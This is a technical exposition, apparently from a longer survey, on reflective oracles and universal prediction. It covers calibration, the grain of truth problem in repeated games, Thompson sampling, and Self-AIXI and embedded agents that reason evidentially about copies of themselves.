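A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% should happen. A. P. Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian predictor assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. Kusum proved that the reflective predictor satisfies a form of calibration on every sequence, including those that no machine could generate.

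The proof again compares the predictor with a modified copy of itself. Suppose that when the predictor gives 1 a probability of 0.7, the next bit is a 1 only 60% of the time. A hypothesis that copies the predictor but changes 0.7 to 0.6 gains on it by an average of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.0226, for each such forecast. If the hypothesis's description and the constant again total 100 bits, its lead would pass the limit of 69.3 after about 3,070 of these forecasts, so the error cannot persist.

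The actual theorem uses weights that depend on the forecast. To test forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, we could give full weight to those between 0.61 and 0.79, and let the weight fall steadily to zero at 0.6 and 0.8. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted average of the bits and the weighted average of the forecasts approaches zero. If the predictor makes only a few forecasts in this range, the theorem implies nothing about them.

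The weights have to vary continuously because the comparison hypothesis must compute them from approximate forecasts. If a weight jumped from 0 to 1 at exactly 0.6, a program might never determine the weight for a forecast of 0.6.

Kusum compares this with similar results for logical inductors. Without extra conditions, a logical inductor's average error is guaranteed only to keep returning close to zero, but under a condition about feedback it converges to zero. The reflective predictor receives each bit before it forecasts the next one, and its average error always converges.

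Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, a predictor that always gives ½ is calibrated but never learns the pattern. The reflective predictor learns the pattern because it also dominates the hypothesis that describes the sequence.

### A sequence that always contradicts the forecast

Suppose someone outside the model chooses each bit after seeing the forecast, always picking the less likely bit, or either one if the forecast is exactly ½. There may not be a machine in the reflective class that generates this sequence, so the guarantee for the contrary world does not apply, but the calibration theorem still does.

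A test can have a weight that rises from 0 when the forecast for 1 is ½ to 1 when it is 0.51. Every bit with positive weight is a 0, although the predictor gave 1 a probability above ½. If infinitely many forecasts were 0.51 or more, the weighted averages of the forecasts and the bits would always differ by at least ½, which contradicts the theorem. The same argument rules out infinitely many forecasts of 0.49 or less. It works for any margin around ½, so the forecasts must approach ½.

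The betting argument behind the theorem also limits the number of exceptions. One of Kusum's comparison hypotheses raises the predictor's probability for 0 by a factor of at least 1.25 whenever the forecast for 1 is 0.51 or more. It never lowers that probability when the forecast is above ½, and it makes no change when the forecast is ½ or below. The hypothesis therefore gains on the predictor every time the forecast is 0.51 or more, and it never loses. If its description and the constant total 100 bits, the forecast can be 0.51 or more at most 310 times. A smaller margin above ½ may take more bits to describe, so this limit does not cover every margin at once.

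The forecasts must also equal ½ exactly at infinitely many positions. If only finitely many did, a machine could store the bits at those positions and find the remaining bits by binary search. The sequence would then be in the reflective class, and the predictor would have to learn it. But the predictor gives each bit a probability of at most ½, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ and cannot dominate a hypothesis that gives them probability 1.

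This sequence also shows why the tests have to be continuous. If a test selected only the bits with forecasts strictly above ½, every bit it selected would be 0, however close to ½ the forecasts were.

### Recovering the hypotheses from the forecasts

The closure property shows that every hypothesis a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts is in the reflective class. Kusum asks whether, conversely, every hypothesis in the standard predictor's class can be computed from that predictor's forecasts.

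Dominance does not guarantee this. Suppose a predictor gives every string a positive probability, and no program can compute a certain infinite sequence of secret bits from its forecasts. A copy of the predictor makes the same forecasts, except for the next bit after each of the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. After the nth of these, the copy doubles the odds of a 1 if the nth secret bit is 1, and halves them if it is 0. No sequence passes through more than one of these histories, so the two predictors' probabilities for any string differ by at most a factor of two, and each predictor dominates the other. But comparing their forecasts reveals all the secret bits, so no program can compute the copy from the original.

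The copy may lie outside the reflective class, so this example does not answer the question. It remains open whether the standard predictor's forecasts are sufficient, and whether any dominant predictor in the class has forecasts that are not sufficient.

Kusum constructed a different predictor whose forecasts are sufficient. It stores information in its forecasts after the same special histories, one for each pair of a hypothesis and a possible past. If the hypothesis gives probability p that the next bit is 1 after that past, the predictor assigns probability (1 + p)/3 to a 1 after the corresponding special history. For p = 0.6, the stored value is 0.533…, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.6. After every other history, the new predictor copies the standard one.

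The new predictor gives every string at least a third of the standard predictor's probability, because a sequence passes through at most one special history and the new forecast there is between ⅓ and ⅔ for either bit. It therefore still dominates the whole class, and its log loss exceeds the standard predictor's by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Recovering a hypothesis may require the forecasts the predictor would make after histories that never occur, so someone who saw only its forecasts along the actual sequence might not be able to recover the hypothesis.

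## Learning to predict other agents of equal power

The players who reach a Nash equilibrium with a single oracle query start with a correct model of their game, including one another's programs. Most players have to learn how others behave by watching them, while the others are also learning.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that players who learn to predict each other can end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The players repeat the same game forever. Everyone sees every action, but each player knows only its own payoffs. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's actions after every possible history of play. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximizes its expected total payoff, with later payoffs counting for less. The theorem requires each prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning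 that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

Because of dominance, a player can learn to predict its opponent even if it initially gives the opponent's true strategy only a tiny probability. If that probability is one in a million and the opponent has two actions, the expected number of rounds in which the player's forecast is off by 0.1 or more is at most 691, however long the game lasts. Once everyone's forecasts are nearly correct, each player is choosing a best response to what the others actually do, which is almost the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

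The players may still be wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes. Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that Kalai and Lehrer construct a different set of strategies, which leads to nearly the same play and in which the others would react as each player expects. Play therefore comes to resemble equilibrium play, even if the players' actual strategies do not form an equilibrium.

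### Why a suitable class was hard to find

Each player's strategy is a best response to its own prior, so the other players' priors must include that strategy. Their strategies are in turn best responses to their priors, so the first player's prior must include those strategies too. The grain of truth problem is to find a rich class of strategies that includes the best responses to priors over that class. A class with just one equilibrium strategy for each player works, but then the players have nothing to learn.

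The class of all strategies is too large for any prior to cover. Nachbar points out that for any forecasting rule, some opponent always takes the action the rule considers less likely.

If a player considers only a simple class of strategies for its opponent, that class tends to leave out the strategy the opponent actually uses. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability in every round. The best response is to estimate that probability from past play and react to it, so neither player uses the fixed-probability strategy the other expects. The class of all computable strategies has a similar problem, because a best response to a mixture of all of them is not computable and so falls outside the class. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

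Kalai and Lehrer did give a small example that works, using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Each round's payoff counts 90% as much as the previous round's. The grim-trigger strategy gₜ cooperates for the first t rounds and then defects forever, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects from the next round on. The class contains gₜ for every whole number t and a version that never defects first.

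If a player is sure that its opponent uses g₅, its best response is g₄. Defecting in the fifth round earns 2 instead of 1, and the opponent was going to defect from the sixth round anyway. A player that is less certain also only has to decide when to start defecting, because once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, and the best response to that is to defect too. The best response is therefore another grim trigger, whatever the prior. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

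Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, breaks this class. Suppose a player gives a probability of 60% to g₀, which always defects, and nearly all the rest to tit for tat. Cooperating from the start is worth about

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 10 = 3.4.

The player can do better by defecting in the first round. If the opponent cooperated in that round, it is almost certainly playing tit for tat, so the player can accept one round of retaliation and cooperate from then on. This is worth about

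0.4 × (2 − 0.9 + 8.1) = 3.68.

The best response defects once and then returns to cooperation. No grim trigger does this, and neither does tit for tat, which never defects first.

### A class built from a shared oracle

Wyeth and colleagues write that the first non-trivial class of this kind, which uses reflective oracles, took 22 years to find. All players share one reflective oracle, and the class contains every strategy that a program with this oracle can compute, including those that ordinary programs can compute. We can list the members of the class, as we can with the reflective predictor's hypotheses.

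The class contains its own best responses for the following reasons:

1. From one player's point of view, the rules of the game and the other players' programs together form a single environment. A program with the oracle can find the probability of any observation in this environment to any accuracy.
2. A program with the oracle can also compute a best response to such an environment, as in the earlier games with many rounds.
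3. To represent its uncertainty, the player models each opponent as a dominant mixture of the whole class, built in the same way as the reflective predictor. This mixture is itself a strategy in the class. A game against such opponents is therefore an environment of the kind described in step 1, and the player's best response is in the class.

The class includes the strategies that Bayesian players use, so the mixture dominates those too. Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth about the others. The players do not have to assume that their opponents are rational, since the class also contains irrational strategies, including ones that never learn.

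The same method gives the subgame perfect equilibrium mentioned earlier when the players know one another's programs. Step 2 provides a procedure that takes the code of the game and of all the players and returns code for one player's best response. By Kleene's recursion theorem, each player's program can reconstruct every player's code, including its own, apply this procedure and run the result. Each program then plays a best response to the others after every history, including histories that never occur. Leike and colleagues note that these strategies are limit-computable if the oracle is.

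### Bayesian players in a known game

Wyeth and colleagues used this class to apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Suppose all the players in a computable repeated game use the dominant mixture to predict one another and play best responses to those predictions. Then for any ε above zero, there is almost surely a round after which play stays within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. "Within ε" means roughly that the players' actual strategies and the equilibrium strategies give nearly the same probabilities to future play, except in unlikely cases. The theorem gives no estimate of when that round comes.

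Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that this result followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The 2025 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, says that the 2016 paper did not prove this or explicitly construct the required class of strategies. The 2016 paper constructed a class of environments instead and concentrated on unknown games. It also stated that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, but this knowledge is unnecessary.

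The result is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomize. If heads and tails have equal expected value, always choosing heads is as good as flipping a coin. Yet in the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players randomize.

Suppose the players care only about the current round. If player 1 kept choosing definite actions, player 2 would learn to predict them and win nearly every round. But player 1 would also learn to predict player 2's winning replies and change its choices to beat them, so the players cannot settle into definite actions. Since a player randomizes only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff, each player's forecast of the other must eventually be exactly ½ in nearly every round. The reflective predictor's forecasts behave similarly on a sequence that always contradicts them.

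The players approach an equilibrium by trying to exploit one another. If an opponent in Rock, Paper, Scissors has mostly played rock, a Bayesian player may well choose paper instead of the equilibrium strategy. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to play an equilibrium strategy from the start. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, their priors may lead them to lasting cooperation or defection.

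### Why Bayesian players can fail in an unknown game

If the players also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian players play Matching Pennies without knowing the game or even that they have an opponent. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins when the coins match, which happens in two thirds of the rounds, and player 2 wins the rest. Either player could win every round by changing their play while the other's stayed the same, but neither ever does.

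The cause is what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior. Suppose player 2 assigns probability 0.1 to the true environment and 0.9 to a version with a trap. The two are identical until player 2 plays tails, after which the trap version gives a reward of 0 forever. Playing tails is therefore worth at most 0.1 per round on average, while always playing heads is worth about a third, so player 2 keeps playing heads. As long as it does, both hypotheses predict the same observations, and the odds stay at nine to one. Player 2 accurately predicts what it sees but never learns that the trap does not exist.

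Knowing the game prevents this failure. A player who knows the game may still have false beliefs about how its opponent would react to an untried move, but an opponent could react that way, so some equilibrium can produce the same play. In Matching Pennies, a player can win half the time on average by flipping a coin, whatever its opponent does, so no equilibrium has player 2 winning only a third of the time.

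### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, adds exploration to Bayesian learning. The player draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. It then updates its probabilities and draws again.

In the example above, player 2 would draw the environment without the trap one time in ten. It would then try tails, and a single win would refute the trap hypothesis, which predicts a reward of 0 every time. The player has to keep each draw long enough to carry out a plan whose rewards come later. This period covers all but a small fraction of the player's discounted future, and the fraction shrinks as the game goes on. If each round counts 90% as much as the previous one, covering half of the future takes 7 rounds and covering 99% takes 44.

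Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap between the value of the player's strategy and the best value available from its current position approaches zero. Leike and colleagues used this to prove convergence in unknown games. For each player, the game and the other players together form an environment in the reflective class, as long as the others' strategies are computable with the oracle. Thompson sampling is computable with the oracle, so this condition holds even when the other players use it too. The single-learner result therefore applies to each player separately, and the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1.

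The two convergence theorems make different assumptions.

| | Bayesian players | Players using Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Known and repeated | Any computable game, which may be unknown and need not repeat |
| Observations | Every player's actions | Each player's own observations and rewards |
| Prior weights | A program may only be able to approximate them from below | Must add up to 1, and a program with the oracle must be able to estimate them |
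| Result | Play almost surely comes to stay close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | The probability that each player is playing an ε-best response approaches 1 |

The stricter condition on the prior weights rules out the usual simplicity weights, which add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues explain that a player who samples an environment using such weights might never get one. Completing the mixture with the oracle does not fix this, because Thompson sampling needs the weight of each environment as well as the combined forecast.

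Asymptotic optimality is also a weak guarantee, because it compares the player only with what is still possible from its current position. If the trap in the example were real, a player using Thompson sampling would eventually fall into it. The player would then receive rewards of 0 forever but still count as optimal, because no strategy could do better from there. The players also do not generally approach a subgame perfect equilibrium, because they cannot learn about parts of an unknown game that they never reach.

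### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Both convergence results seem to conflict with earlier proofs that learning of this kind is impossible. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considers three properties that one might want a class of strategies to have:

- **Learnability:** if both players use strategies in the class, each learns to predict the other.
- **Consistency:** each player has a strategy in the class that is as close as we like to a best response.
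- **Diversity:** the class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails. It also meets a purity condition. For every randomizing strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.

Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, including Matching Pennies and Rock, Paper, Scissors, no beliefs make all three possible. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception because in a single round, defection is always at least as good as cooperation.

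Suppose each player in Matching Pennies expects the other to always play heads, always play tails, or flip a fair coin every round. Each can learn to predict any of these strategies, but a best response must use what the player has learned, for example by switching to heads after seeing the opponent play heads. None of the three strategies does this, so a player who best responds is using a strategy the other did not expect. Adding strategies that react to past play would make the best responses more complicated too.

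The general proof pairs each deterministic strategy with an "evil twin." In Matching Pennies, player 2 can win every round by playing the evil twin of player 1's strategy. The diversity condition ensures that this twin is in the class, since it follows the same rule as player 1's strategy with the actions renamed. If player 1 could learn to predict the twin, it would expect to lose every round with its own strategy and to win half of them by flipping a coin. So if player 1's strategy is optimal under its beliefs, player 1 cannot learn to predict that strategy's twin.

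Nachbar extends the proof to randomizing strategies by using the fact that a player randomizes only among equally good actions. If a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is any deterministic strategy that always chooses one of those actions. The purity condition guarantees that the class contains such a strategy, and its evil twin again leads to a contradiction. The argument also covers strategies that are only approximately optimal.

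Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective class violates the purity condition. Given a numbering of all the oracle machines, a strategy R for a game with actions 0 and 1 can ask the oracle in round t whether machine t plays 1 with probability greater than ½ after the current history, then play the opposite of the answer. Any deterministic strategy in the class belongs to some machine, say number 40. In round 40, the oracle's answer matches that machine's action, so R is certain to take the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes an action in some round that R has no chance of taking in that round.

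Coin-flipping programs without an oracle satisfy the purity condition. If such a program always halts, another program can estimate its action probabilities to within 0.1 and always choose the action with the higher estimate. With a reflective oracle, two estimates of the same probability may differ slightly, and if they fall on opposite sides of the point where the choice changes, the choice is random again. Removing this randomness would require a test for exact ties, which the oracle does not provide.

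This fully answers the theorem, but much of Nachbar's broader point still stands. Nachbar argued that players who both predict and optimize must have coordinated to some extent before play begins. A shared oracle is coordination of this kind, since it settles in advance how each player breaks ties. But sharing an oracle requires far less coordination than starting in equilibrium, because the players can begin without knowing which of infinitely many programs they face.

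Norman (2022) gives a different reply in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. For convergence, players must be able to learn optimal play, but they don't need to be able to learn every strategy in the class. Norman shows that this weaker form of learnability is consistent with best responses in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

### When payoffs can be any real number

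Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) gives another negative result, this time for players who are uncertain about one another's payoffs. In its version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner a snack or drink that depends on how the pennies landed. If both show heads, player B buys player A an ice cream cone. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

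Suppose that after ten rounds, B predicts that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B randomizes only if its two actions have exactly equal expected value at this probability, which requires B's utilities for the four outcomes to satisfy an exact equation. If the utilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance of this is zero. There are finitely many possible histories of each length, so only countably many forecasts could produce a tie, and the chance that any of them does is still zero. The players therefore almost surely never randomize. But they cannot both predict well without randomizing, because whenever both make definite choices, one player loses and would have chosen differently if it had predicted the other correctly.

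This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, in zero-sum games whose equilibria use every action and whose payoffs have been changed slightly at random. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. The result holds for every prior and every learning rule based on observed actions. An outside observer might still see heads and tails in the equilibrium proportions, even though neither player is randomizing.

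Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective class is countable, so it cannot include every real-valued payoff. They also argue that the oracle can produce the exact ties that Foster and Young consider infinitely unlikely. A player's mixture includes machines that sometimes fail to halt, and the oracle's completion of these machines affects the forecast. The oracle can therefore move the forecast to exactly the value at which two actions tie.

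The oracle's random answers at ties can have the same effect. Suppose player 2 gets $3 for playing tails against heads, $2 for playing heads against tails, and nothing if the pennies match. Its actions tie only if it predicts heads from player 1 with probability 0.4. Let player 2 give a weight of 0.75 to player 1's actual program and 0.25 to a program that plays heads 80% of the time. If player 1's own actions tie, the oracle can make player 1 play heads with probability 0.267. Player 2's forecast is then

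0.75 × 0.267 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4.

As player 2 becomes surer of player 1's program, the required probability approaches 0.4, which is player 1's equilibrium strategy.

However, the oracle's ability to produce ties does not help if the payoffs can be any real numbers. Once we fix the oracle, the mixture gives one forecast after each finite history, so there are only countably many forecasts. Payoffs drawn afterward from a continuous range almost surely produce no tie at any of them. Foster and Young's theorem therefore also applies to players who use the oracle's forecasts. The two results are compatible because a program cannot contain infinitely many random digits, so these players' strategies are outside the reflective class.

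Excluding such payoffs matters little in practice, since rounding them to 100 decimal places brings the players back into the class. The convergence theorem then applies whatever the rounded payoffs are, but learning may take longer. Four payoffs with 100 random decimal places each take about 1,330 bits to describe. With simplicity weights, this adds about 460 to the limit on an opponent's expected sum of squared forecast errors. Each further digit raises the limit, and with infinitely many digits there is no limit.

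## Agents that also predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions and assuming it will choose the best one at every later step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that instead predicts its own future actions. Later work gave agents a single belief about themselves and the world, so that an agent's own action can be evidence about what others will do. Such an agent may cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

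### Forecasting instead of planning

Self-AIXI keeps a Bayesian mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and another over policies, which are rules that give the probabilities of the agent's next action after every history. It gives more weight to the policies that predicted its past actions well. To choose an action, it uses the environment mixture to predict what will happen and the policy mixture to predict its own later actions. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these predictions, so it optimizes only the current step.

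Suppose that each day the agent can either take $4 or open a box. If it opens the box, it can take $10 or leave with nothing. AIXI's search finds the best plan, which is to open the box and take the $10. Self-AIXI instead forecasts what it would do with an open box. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to taking the $10, it values opening the box at $6, which is more than $4, so it opens the box. It then compares $10 with nothing and takes the $10. The policy mixture updates on this action, so the next day's forecast is higher. As the agent learns to predict its own improvements, its forecasts can come to match the results of long-range planning.

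MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses a similar idea. It trains a network to predict the moves that its search finds, then uses the network to guide later searches. Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of why this works. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

### A class that contains the agent's own policy

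Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself only if its policy mixture gives some weight to the policy it follows. Catt and colleagues assumed this and left the search for a suitable class of policies to future work. Finding such a class is the grain of truth problem with a single player. Adding the agent's policy to an existing class may not work, because the addition changes the agent's forecast of itself, which may in turn change its policy.

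Wyeth and colleagues solved this problem with the same reflective class they used for several players. The agent predicts its own actions with the dominant mixture of that class. The argument that best responses belong to the class also shows that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to it, though the policy may be randomized.

One version of the result requires that an ordinary program can estimate the environment mixture's forecasts. No program can list all the environments that meet this standard, so Wyeth and colleagues also give a version in which the environments and policies share one oracle. They doubt that separate players would share an oracle, but find it sensible for one agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and the world. The real world need not contain an oracle, as long as it behaves like some environment in the class.

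Wyeth and colleagues also corrected the definition of Self-AIXI. The original formula for an action's value does not update the policy mixture on that action. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.3 to a policy that opens the box and takes the $10, and 0.7 to a policy that takes the $4 but would leave with nothing if the box were open. By the original formula, opening the box is worth 0.3 × $10 = $3, so the agent takes the $4. Only the first policy opens the box, so if the agent updates on opening it, it becomes certain that it will take the $10, and opening the box is worth $10.

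Wyeth and colleagues describe the original formula as a kind of one-step causal decision theory and the corrected definition as evidential. They think the original formula was probably a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of the 2023 paper.

### Convergence conditions that remain unproved

Self-AIXI may fail to match AIXI even when its policy is in the class. Suppose it expects that, after opening the box, it would take the $10 only 30% of the time, even with the corrected definition. It therefore takes the $4 every day. It would in fact take the $10 if it opened the box, but it never opens it, so it may never correct the forecast. It earns $6 a day less than it could, even though it predicts its actual behavior perfectly.

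The convergence theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy." The agent's shortfall at any point in its history is the value of the best possible behavior minus the value of the behavior it forecasts. Roughly, the assumption is that the expected shortfall after the worst available action is at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the action the agent takes. If each round's reward counts γ times as much as the previous round's, 1 + α must be less than 1/γ.

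With γ = 0.9, the shortfall after the worst action can therefore be at most about 11% larger. Suppose each day in the box example has two rounds, with all payments in the second, and the agent always expects to take the $4 on later days. Its shortfall is then about 27% larger after opening the box than after choosing the $4, so the condition fails.

The proof needs this limit because small errors can add up over time. If changing only the current action would gain less than β on average, the expected shortfall is less than

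β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

For β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.18. It grows without limit as 1 + α approaches 1/γ.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except for some exotic classes. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it for any combination of policy and environment classes, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

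Two further results rely on additional assumptions. The main theorem compares Self-AIXI with AIXI by the agent's own estimate of the environment. For their performance to match in the true environment, the agent's model must also become accurate about what would happen under AIXI's policy, although the agent observes only the results of its own policy. Self-AIXI also learns to act optimally in every environment of a class if some sequence of policies can do so, provided that the behavior the agent predicts for itself is nearly as good, by its own estimate, as that sequence. Catt and colleagues had not found any interesting classes that meet this condition.

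*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the off-policy condition by letting the agent plan several steps ahead before it relies on its self-forecast. If the number of steps grows without limit and any approximation errors shrink to zero, the agent approaches a best response to its own beliefs. In the box example, planning two steps ahead is enough to find the $10. However, looking several steps ahead brings back much of the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to replace.

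### One belief about self and world

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its own policy only from its actions, and its beliefs about the environment only from its observations and rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the separate mixtures over policies and environments with a single mixture over "universes." Each universe generates both the agent's actions and everything the agent observes, so an action can change the agent's beliefs about the rest of the world.

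For example, suppose an agent knows that it shares a design with another agent, but not what the design is. It gives probability ½ to a universe in which both agents always cooperate and ½ to one in which both always defect. If it cooperates, only the first universe remains possible, so it becomes certain that the other agent cooperates too. If it kept its beliefs about its own actions separate from its beliefs about the other agent, it would give the other agent's cooperation a probability of ½ whatever it did.

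The paper measures this connection by dividing the probability of a universe by the product of the probabilities of the agent's policy and the environment, then taking the logarithm. Here the result is log₂(½ / (½ × ½)), or 1 bit. If the logarithm is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs.

Such connections can arise when two agents share an origin, like AI systems built from the same base model, or when they have found similar solutions to the same problem. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior always contains some such connection. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight. Joint beliefs also never predict worse than the corresponding separate beliefs when averaged over the agent's prior.

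### A Prisoner's Dilemma with joint beliefs

The following table gives an agent's payoffs in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the agent believes that the other's move will match its own with probability c, whichever move it makes. It expects 3c from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 4c from defecting. Cooperating is better when 3c > 5 − 4c, which means c > 5/7, or about 0.71. If c is 0.8, the agent expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. If c is 0.6, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

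The causal agents that play Nash equilibria instead assume that the other player cooperates with the same probability q whichever action they consider. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is always more. The two calculations use the same payoffs but differ in whether they hold the other player's probability of cooperating fixed. Neither requires one player's move to cause the other's.

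An agent can also learn c from experience. The paper analyzes two identical agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and do not know at first that they are identical. We can work through a similar case with the payoffs above, in which each agent gives a probability of 0.3 to the other being an exact copy and otherwise expects their moves to match half the time. In the first round, c is 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65, so both defect. This match raises the probability of a copy to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, and c to about 0.73, so both cooperate from the second round on.

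The agents may never start cooperating if an unrelated opponent might also defect forever, because a long run of mutual defection is then weaker evidence that the opponent is a copy. In the paper's example, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let m be the prior probability that an unrelated policy always defects against a defector. The agents eventually cooperate if the initial probability that the opponent is a copy is above m/(1 + m), and otherwise defect forever. For m = 0.1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

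### Embedded equilibria

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own joint beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The paper proves that agents with joint beliefs approach such equilibria in repeated games if their beliefs contain a grain of truth about the universe they are in and give every finite history a positive probability.

If both agents always cooperate, correct predictions of their play do not determine what would follow a defection. The paper defines the missing belief as a limit. If an agent gives mutual cooperation probability 1 − ε and mutual defection probability ε, then defecting would make it certain that the other had defected too, however small ε is. It therefore expects 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But if the agent instead gives probability ε to the outcome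 where it alone defects, it expects 5 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Both beliefs fit the same observed play as ε approaches zero.

The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium, which removes some of this freedom. All the agents know one another's policies and use the same probability distribution to judge what an untried action would imply about the others. For two identical copies, this distribution could rule out the two making different moves. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some distribution, but so is mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a Nash equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium either, because in a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers ignoring its signal assumes that the others will still follow theirs. Agents that start with identical mixtures approach embedded equilibria in repeated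 games.

In more general environments, where agents must also learn the rewards, subjective embedded equilibrium is too permissive to be very useful. In any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Dogmatic priors suffice, such as the belief in a trap that kept a player from trying tails in Matching Pennies. The same is true of subjective Nash equilibrium, the corresponding concept for agents with separate beliefs.

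### The reflective universal inductor

The convergence results require a class of universes that can contain the agents themselves, which ordinary Solomonoff induction does not provide. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, an agent that uses a single Solomonoff mixture to predict both actions and observations. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this agent's behavior lies outside its own class of hypotheses, and the agent fails to learn some adversarial sequences.

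A reflective oracle and the paper's alternative oracle each provide a suitable class. The alternative oracle answers queries only about the forecasts of a single mixture, the reflective universal inductor, whose programs can all query the oracle. Each query specifies a history, a possible next bit and a threshold, and the oracle answers by the same rules as a reflective oracle.

The two constructions differ in how they treat programs that never halt. Suppose a mixture puts weight ½ on a fair coin and ½ on a program that loops forever. The reflective universal inductor assigns probability ¼ to each possible first bit and leaves the other half unassigned. Once a first bit appears, it drops the looping program and assigns probability ½ to each possible second bit. A reflective oracle could instead complete the looping program as one that always outputs 1. The mixture would then assign probability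 ¾ to a first 1 and, after seeing it, 5/6 to another 1.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Any machine | The mixture's own forecast |
| Programs that never halt | The oracle completes their probabilities arbitrarily | They add nothing to the forecast |
| Prior weights | Agents may use different priors | All agents use the same prior |
| Queries for each output bit | No limit | A limit the program must compute in advance |
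| Planning | Can cover an infinite future | Covers a limited number of steps, then relies on the self-forecast |

The paper leaves open whether a given prior allows more than one reflective universal inductor, so the problem of choosing among several consistent answers may remain.

### Whether an action should count as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for using evidential decision theory. The theory allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory rules out, and it suits current machine learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. The paper also cites thought experiments by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which causal agents choose inconsistently over time and evidential agents do not.

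The usual causal objection still applies. An agent that cooperates because c is 0.8 gives up reward whatever the other player does, in exchange for favorable evidence about what that player is doing. "Reflective Oracles" accepts something close to this description, saying that its agents "act as if their actions decide which universe they live in." It defends this reasoning on the grounds that two copies who use it each get a reward of 3, while two causal agents each get 1.

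Agents with separate beliefs can sometimes cooperate too. In the paper's example, an agent cooperates if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its move, because it then believes its move will cause the other agent's. An agent with joint beliefs can cooperate without that false belief. It only has to think that the other agent may be similar to it, and an agent that prefers simple explanations already gives this possibility some weight.

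Catt and colleagues argue that keeping Self-AIXI's model of itself separate from its model of the world makes the agent easier to interpret and verify, because people can examine the self-model on its own. Their argument assumes that the self-model is a Bayesian mixture and not a black box.

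## What the idealization says about real predictors

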